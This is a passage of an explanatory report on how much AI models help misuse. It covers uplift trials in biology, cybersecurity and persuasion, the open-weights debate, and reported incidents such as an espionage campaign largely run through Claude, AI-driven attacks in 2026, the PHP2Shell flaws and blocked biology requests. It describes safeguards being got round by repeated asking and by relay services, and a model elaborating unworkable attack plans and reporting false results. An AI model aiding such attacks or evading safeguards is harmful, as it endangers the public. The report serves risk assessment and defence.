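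Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. A would-be attacker might use the best-known chatbot. They also doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* similarly argues that a careless virus laboratory doesn't become acceptable because there is another one. It adds that a developer can make any single increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps.

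These objections apply more to using competitors as the baseline than to marginal risk itself. Comparing a model with what was available before AI is still the best way to find out what AI contributes. But a regulator deciding how much danger people should have to live with also needs to know the total risk.

### How the US government applied the idea in 2024

President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked for a study of dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone could obtain. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments and received 332. In July 2024 it published its answer, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

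1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. The risk is greater than that from other technology, such as search engines or less capable AI models.
3. Future open models would add to the risk beyond what open models already on the internet allow.

The last condition was practical, because new rules could do little about models already circulating freely and would work best on future ones. Mistral AI, a French company, had released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the copying. But the condition also meant that NTIA's baseline rose with every release. NTIA did caution that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another.

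NTIA concluded that no model then available, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It said future models might, but that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would still need equipment, materials and expertise. It found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It thought the largest near-term increase might come from deceptive messages, and that hackers with working methods might not bother to change them.

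NTIA decided that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights nor permanently ruling out restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and prepare to act. This was reasonable for 2024, but NTIA acknowledged that the government might get proof that a model is dangerous only after its release, when it is too late to restrict open weights.

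### The argument over open weights since then

The lag has since shrunk, at least for hacking. AISI found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed the best closed models by six to ten months, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in 2026, trailed by four to seven months. AISI also reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

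The dispute became heated in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against such models. In response, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders may be unable to detect the failures of closed models.

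Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate businesses are not the ones likely to launch attacks. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

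Both sides have money at stake. Many of the letter's signatories build on open models or sell the chips and computing power to run them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

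Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, has accepted much of the case for caution. Its staff co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, an AI safety group. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its publisher cannot monitor users or shut them out. They would judge an open model by the most that a skilled and well-funded user could get it to do.

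Z.AI released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through the company's service. Z.AI released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Released weights still can't be recalled, but a staged release gives defenders some time with the model before everyone else has it.

### When defence gains more than attack

Defenders benefit from dual use whenever they find a flaw first. In an example from Murphy and Stone, Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before release.

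A 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, summarised by Murphy and Stone, suggests when finding software flaws favours the defender. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not yet found and fixed, so the defender needs to find them all. But a program that does not change has a finite number of flaws. More investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot.

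AI that helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws could make software less secure at first and more secure later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides search independently and equally well, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds ten, of which the defender has fixed one, so nine remain usable. If each finds half, 25 remain usable, and if each finds 90%, nine do.

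Real programs keep changing, and each change can introduce new flaws, so defenders may never reach the safe end of this range, and many do not try. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Firms without these measures have relied partly on being unprofitable to attack, and cheaper attacks remove that protection.

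*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives more hopeful evidence from live competitions in which AI agents on each side attacked the other's computers while keeping their own running. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service available, there was no statistically significant difference between the agents' success rates in attack and defence. This is evidence that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage, but both sides competed under the same rules, and a hospital with old software and no spare staff does not face attackers on equal terms.

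Defenders gain most when they get capable models early, know their own systems, and can install fixes quickly. Uren reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected security firms and researchers early access to advanced models so they could search major open-source projects for bugs. In July 2026, the developers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's computers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days, many probably found with AI. Each fix protects only the people who install it, and they may have a few months to do so before open models catch up, based on AISI's figures.

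Misuse outside software may have no quick fix. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute because it would have to reach people's bodies, not just their computers. An image model is even less useful to a victim of the fake sexual images it produced, because generating more images doesn't remove the ones already online.

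## How much does AI help people with harmful aims in controlled studies?

To measure how much AI helps people, researchers run uplift trials, which resemble drug trials. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. If people chose their own groups, the most capable might all choose AI, and researchers would mistake the effect of the volunteers' ability for an effect of the AI.

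The control group has internet access because, as Anthropic argues, the internet is the alternative that a would-be attacker could reach most easily. An uplift trial therefore measures only one part of marginal risk, the chance that a person who tries will succeed. It doesn't measure how many people would try.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign a safer task that needs similar skills. Volunteers may produce a harmless virus, write a plan for experts to grade, or break into a practice network. Each task leaves out part of a real attack, and the results depend heavily on which part is left out.

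The first well-known trials were OpenAI's test of GPT-4 and an exercise by the American research institute RAND, both from 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), neither found that AI gave a statistically significant benefit over the internet, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

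*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a real biology laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most of the volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

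The volunteers could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and they were told only the goal of each task. They had to find their own method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet on computers that blocked AI tools. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' abilities more than their safeguards. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

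Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the study used this virus because it cannot replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study, and because it is generally simpler to make than influenza. Success in making it would not show that someone could make a dangerous virus, but widespread failure would be somewhat reassuring.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table shows Active Site's figures for each task.

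| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA, a relative of DNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on every task except assembling DNA. Its clearest gain was in growing cells, where it had a higher success rate and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rate narrowly missed statistical significance among all the volunteers, but reached it among those who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

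Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that novices with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as novices without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because they devised it after seeing how few people had finished, but it makes better use of the data.

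Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number of people who succeed for each one who fails). The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from AI in mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

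The results also show why it is risky to estimate an attacker's overall chance of success by multiplying the chances at each step. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks suggests that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would complete all of them. The actual rates were well above that because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. This was partly because the study required volunteers to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. But a careful person is also likely to do well at several tasks, so an attacker's ability may matter more than the multiplication implies.

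### Why novices gained more at a computer

A study of computer-based tasks, also from February 2026, found a much larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting to programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

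In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it. This is a large effect, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The design was less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Alternating has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves, but it isn't random assignment. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and each typically did one task, either with or without AI.

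In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while the experts scored 22%. This comparison favours the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

A likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that a model can do a computer task almost by itself, while laboratory work requires someone to handle the liquids, keep the samples clean and notice when cells look unhealthy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a novice could have scored higher by copying the model's answer more often. Better models do not explain the difference, since both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's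 Claude Opus 4, among others.

Biologists call this practical skill tacit knowledge because it is hard to learn from written instructions. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Professionals seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

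One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks suggests another limit on how much AI helps. For a long virology problem, they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that AI had been useful mainly for finding the right information, so it added little once everyone had it. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

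The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas volunteers in the Active Site trial had to complete three difficult tasks to succeed on the main measure. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different designs.

A trial of cyberattacks shows that people can fail at long tasks even when the tasks require no laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants were allowed to use AI as they tried to complete three practice attacks from start to finish.

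In most cases, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical skills. Novices' gains were largest on the opening questions, which suggests AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish.

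Safeguards also had some effect. Half of those using AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those people had to ask three or more further times. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, possibly because questions in a biology quiz look less suspicious than requests for help with a break-in.

### How wrong advice limited the novices

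Few people in the Active Site trial assembled the DNA correctly, and at first a lack of practical skill seemed to explain why. Before any laboratory work, they had to identify the right pieces from a list of genetic sequences, a computer task that AI should have been able to help with. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have failed in the laboratory.

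Rodriguez, Mak and Admans overturned much of this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, studied the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many volunteers recorded as choosing the right DNA had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

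In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The earlier figures had implied a laboratory success rate of 21%. Laboratory work was still hard for novices, but about half of those who requested materials had a plan that would have failed however well they carried it out.

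Much of this was due to the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice and responded poorly to badly written questions. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and are much less sensitive to how well a question is written.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that some of the others might have failed even with a workable plan.

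AI's unreliability had therefore been limiting misuse. A novice who cannot tell good advice from bad may spend weeks following a confidently stated error that an expert might notice at once. This protection was unintended, and honest users have good reason to want AI to be more reliable.

The same improvement could soon make the 2025 results outdated. Better advice should produce greater uplift, although only another laboratory trial can show how much. The volunteers' opinions suggest that access alone is not enough. Between the second and eighth weeks, volunteers with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The heaviest users were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

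SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that a lack of laboratory experience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this view. The organisers expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half managed it even without AI. But assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected, even though the trial used a virus that is easy to produce.

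### Trials with trained biologists

An attacker with a biology degree would be more likely than a novice to notice bad advice. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company tested the model, reports a trial with people who had doctorates in biology but no expertise in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and did no laboratory work. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards for the trial, and graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the plan fail.

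| Group | Number of people | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best one contained two critical failures. The lower average number of errors means that an expert would have less to correct, but the danger did not necessarily grow in proportion, because a plan with four fatal errors still fails, just as one with seven does.

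The groups are too small for precise comparisons between models. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors on average than people with its successor, Opus 4.6, but this difference probably reflects chance or the conditions of the trials. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three days.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times as an agent. Its plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those of the biologists who used it. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to the written plans, though a person would still have to carry them out. Anthropic notes that there is a large gap between even a perfect plan and carrying it out, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

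In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. Some graders noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise.

Later tests found that AI can partly replace specialist knowledge. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked six teams to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three worked with plant diseases. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility.

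Expert graders estimated that without AI the teams would have needed 72.5 working days on average to do what they did in 16 hours. This estimate suggests how useful the model might be to scientists, but the exercise did not measure how much AI helped, because it compared generalists with specialists and every team had AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for its September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists scored slightly higher this time, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but specialists noticed some technical problems that the model missed.

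In the June tests, five teams of three non-experts reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a catastrophic attack, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. According to the September card, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The model is therefore still an imperfect substitute for an expert.

These small trials have influenced important decisions. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, this judgment rests largely on tests involving people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also published many of the results that make the model look dangerous.

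### Persuading people

Persuasion needs no laboratory or long plan, so a model that writes well can do most of the persuading itself. Experiments on AI persuasion have found large effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

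The alternative to AI here was a skilled person, whereas in a biology trial it is a novice with a search engine. Skilled people are expensive to hire and can each hold only one conversation at a time, so a model that matches them could make persuasion much cheaper. Raising money is also a dual-use skill, although we can't infer from success with donations how many pensioners would send their savings to a fraudster.

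Covert persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinion by 21 points.

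One plausible reason is that the chatbot could make its secret arguments only when users mentioned the policy, whereas the open conversation was almost entirely about it. If so, a propagandist with a persuasive chatbot may find it harder to get people to talk to it about the right subject than to find a good argument.

The result is reassuring about the risk that the company behind a popular chatbot, or someone who has tampered with it, might slip political arguments into everyday conversations. It is less reassuring about chatbots that argue openly. Even a 1-point change might matter if it affected hundreds of millions of people before a close vote, but the experiment measured opinions on one policy, not how people voted.

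### What uplift trials cannot show

There is little evidence about how much AI helps experts doing laboratory work, because the trials of trained biologists tested written plans and the largest laboratory trial tested novices. Experts might be able to use good advice and recognise bad advice. A senior author on the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define in original research, and dangerous subjects need closer supervision.

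The trials also provide little evidence about organised groups. Chan and colleagues argue that a lone attacker might gain information but still lack the skill or equipment to use it, whereas members of a group could pool their skills and equipment. A government with its own laboratories might gain less relative to what it can already do, but even a modest improvement could have serious consequences. Most of these trials tested general-purpose chatbots, so questions also remain about specialised biological models.

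Volunteers differ from real attackers in ways that could make the results too high or too low. Active Site's volunteers had a laboratory, materials and hourly pay, whereas an attacker might have to obtain equipment secretly. But an attacker could study at home, ask other people for help and continue for longer than eight weeks. The organisers forbade all three so they could isolate the effect of AI.

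Trials of this size cannot measure rare successes either. If AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, probably none of 77 volunteers would succeed, with or without it. Researchers therefore choose easier tasks, on which enough people succeed to allow a comparison, and have to guess how the results apply to harder ones. Also, if an AI agent can carry out most of an attack by itself, a trial that measures how well people use a chatbot will miss much of the danger.

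Models also change faster than researchers can test them. According to the METR article, companies launched four leading models during the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the trial ended, and the reanalysis that explained many of the failures appeared almost nine months after that. By then, the models had improved on some of the points where the novices went wrong.

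The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker automated tests between them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some automated biology tests, but it needed four people's full attention for more than a year. The proposal depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a trial reveals a problem after release. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on this, so they would need the results before publishing the weights.

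## What misuse has been seen in practice?

Trials measure what volunteers can do with AI when researchers ask them to try. Evidence of what criminals and spies do with it is less systematic, and comes from AI companies that notice suspicious customers, security firms that investigate break-ins, and victims who complain to the police. None of them sees every case, and they differ considerably in how well they know that AI was involved.

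### Espionage with Claude in 2025

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes an attack by a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

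Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At the busiest times, the model made several requests a second, which no human team could match. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, which is work Claude is supposed to help with.

Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so its operators had to check its results. Wrong advice held back the novices in the Active Site trial, and in 2025 it slowed down professionals too.

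Anthropic knew this because it had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. Outsiders have to take its word for much of the story, since it named no victims and left out the technical traces that defenders normally share, which several security researchers criticised. The 80 to 90% figure describes how the group divided the labour, not whether it needed AI to carry out the attacks. A state's hackers could presumably have attacked 30 organisations without AI, given more people or more time.

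### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, agents were attacking organisations in many sectors. On November 24, 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government agency that helps organisations protect their computers, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers were using software that lets an AI model carry out an attack as an agent, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Developers wrote these programs for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find the weak points. Attackers paired them with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers.

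The NCSC judged that the agents attacked no new weaknesses, and that a typical attacker could already do everything their tools did. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and did not get tired. An agent might need only minutes to find a forgotten digital key that no one had noticed for years. But the agents also generated a lot of activity, which made them easy to detect, and the NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

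Calling attacks "not novel" can sound more reassuring than it should, because cheap, persistent attacks on familiar weaknesses are what we would expect if poorly protected firms were no longer, in Murphy and Stone's terms, too unprofitable to attack.

The NCSC's message had been somewhat different three weeks earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on November 3 its chief executive expected a surge in incidents because AI was uncovering so many software flaws, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Both statements may be true, since the attacks in the later report relied largely on long-neglected weaknesses, such as unprotected access points, and may have had little to do with the newly discovered flaws. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability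 demands a response* (2026) also warned about what the newest models can do, though attackers may not be using them yet.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is an increase from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counted them whether or not AI was involved. A single attack on a company that stores data for many others could also produce a lot of reports.

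American agencies have given less detail. On December 5, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI named neither the victims nor the culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

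Bosch (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, reports that US officials believe attackers used an AI tool called Artex in intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Artex was reportedly also behind an October breach at the European Commission, and the NCSC named it as the attack program getting the most attention.

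### How AI found the PHP flaws

A clear example of dual use in 2026 came from research meant to make the internet safer. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in 2024 in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Nobody fixed the bugs because nobody could find a way to exploit them. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif looked again with the help of AI and developed working attacks from two flaws that were more than a decade old.

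*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) dates the discovery to August and credits OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts. The people using AI here were defenders trying to get PHP repaired. But to show that an old bug was worth fixing, they had to show that it could do damage, and a working demonstration would be just as useful to an attacker.

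Releasing the fixes was also risky because they would show attackers where the flaw was. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to build a working attack before website owners could install the fixes. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language, therefore spent months quietly arranging for the biggest web-hosting companies to get the fixes first. It planned to release them to everyone on October 21.

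Word leaked shortly before the release. Many sites went offline as a precaution, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the organisations that temporarily limited access. ("PHP2Shell" is the nickname for the two flaws.)

Amazon detected the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, four days before the patches came out, and mass activity began soon after the release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker suggests that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws on their own. By October 22, attempts had reached the millions, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*.

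Very few of these attempts are known to have succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes by October 29. Another firm, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls, the devices that screen traffic into a network. In 22 cases, the intruders only left themselves a way back in. The other two firewalls belonged to an organisation that appeared to be affiliated with the US government. There, the intruders took passwords and keys and probably still had access. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, in a separate case, attackers obtained password data from a European government body, and that there were signs they had used AI agents.

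The feared mass break-ins had not happened by the end of October. Irei asks whether the alarm was a "real emergency or mass hysteria". The small number of victims alone cannot settle this, because either successful preparation or an exaggerated threat could explain it. There is some evidence for each. The largest hosts had a head start on the repairs, which must have removed many targets. But the flaws were also hard to exploit, and attackers generally had to adapt their method to each kind of target. Whittaker thinks the defenders did well and were also lucky.

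AI helped the defenders more than the attackers in this case, at least at first. Defenders had a restricted model and months of secrecy, whereas most attackers had only days. This advantage will not last for everyone. Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, and AI can now find flaws faster than a small group of maintainers can deal with them. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is getting more bug reports while the number of people working on the language stays about the same.

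### Five requests for help with biology

There is much less evidence of biological misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These include five cases in which scientists used Claude, or tried to, for work that could have supported biological weapons development. There is no sign that any of the scientists produced a weapon.

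*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the cases concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism to give it a new or stronger property. In one, a researcher wanted help with a grant application for a project to modify chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how well it spreads and evades the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Other cases involved venoms and toxins that cannot spread from person to person, bird flu, and the group of viruses that includes smallpox.

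None of the users in these cases asked for a weapon. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told the *New York Times* that "it's an incredibly nuanced situation," a remark repeated in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Scientists do gain-of-function research to learn which mutations to watch for, so the same grant application could come from someone who wants to prevent an epidemic or someone who wants to cause one. A person with bad intentions has every reason to sound like a legitimate researcher. According to Anthropic, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, sophisticated users exploit this ambiguity to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'".

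Anthropic learned more from the circumstances than from the requests themselves. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, which Klein found concerning, although he said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon. Armies also study diseases to protect their own soldiers. In one of the cases, researchers had reached Claude through an outside service that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected requests to another company's model. This suggests that they expected refusals, but it does not prove that they wanted a weapon, because a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable might use such a service just to get a better chatbot.

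These are only possible cases of misuse as long as the purpose is unknown. Anthropic regarded the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers doing serious dual-use work "routinely evade our access controls", not as evidence that Claude was bringing a biological attack closer. It argues that a supplier has to know who its users are and keep some record of what they do, because it cannot judge a request from the words alone.

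The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic's older models could not yet meaningfully assist with dangerous biological research in the company's own tests. Its newer models are more capable, and Anthropic has restricted what they will do in biology. But if a service passes refused requests to other companies' models, whether the user gets help depends on the company with the weakest safeguards.

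Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published these cases, and such a report is advertising for the power of its models and the care it takes to guard them. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who once oversaw a review of US preparedness for biological threats, read the report before publication and thought it supported the concern that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

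### Fraud

Fraud is far more common than biological misuse, but its extent is hard to measure. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that harm from AI-generated scams was well documented, but that there was little systematic data on how common or serious it was. As evidence that the tools work, the report cites an experiment in which listeners mistook an AI imitation of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

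In the best-known case, in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues.

The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, according to its annual report on internet crime. Losses from these complaints came to about $893 million, roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses from all complaints that year.

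The true share could be higher or lower. Victims cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote a fraudster's fluent letter, so they are unlikely to mention AI when they complain. Someone who hears a grandson's voice on the phone and later learns that he never called is much more likely to suspect AI. The FBI's figure therefore probably covers fake voices and faces better than AI-written text, which may be the most widespread use. But some victims may blame AI for a trick that a good mimic could have managed, and a fraudster who used AI might have stolen the same money without it.

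### Sexual images

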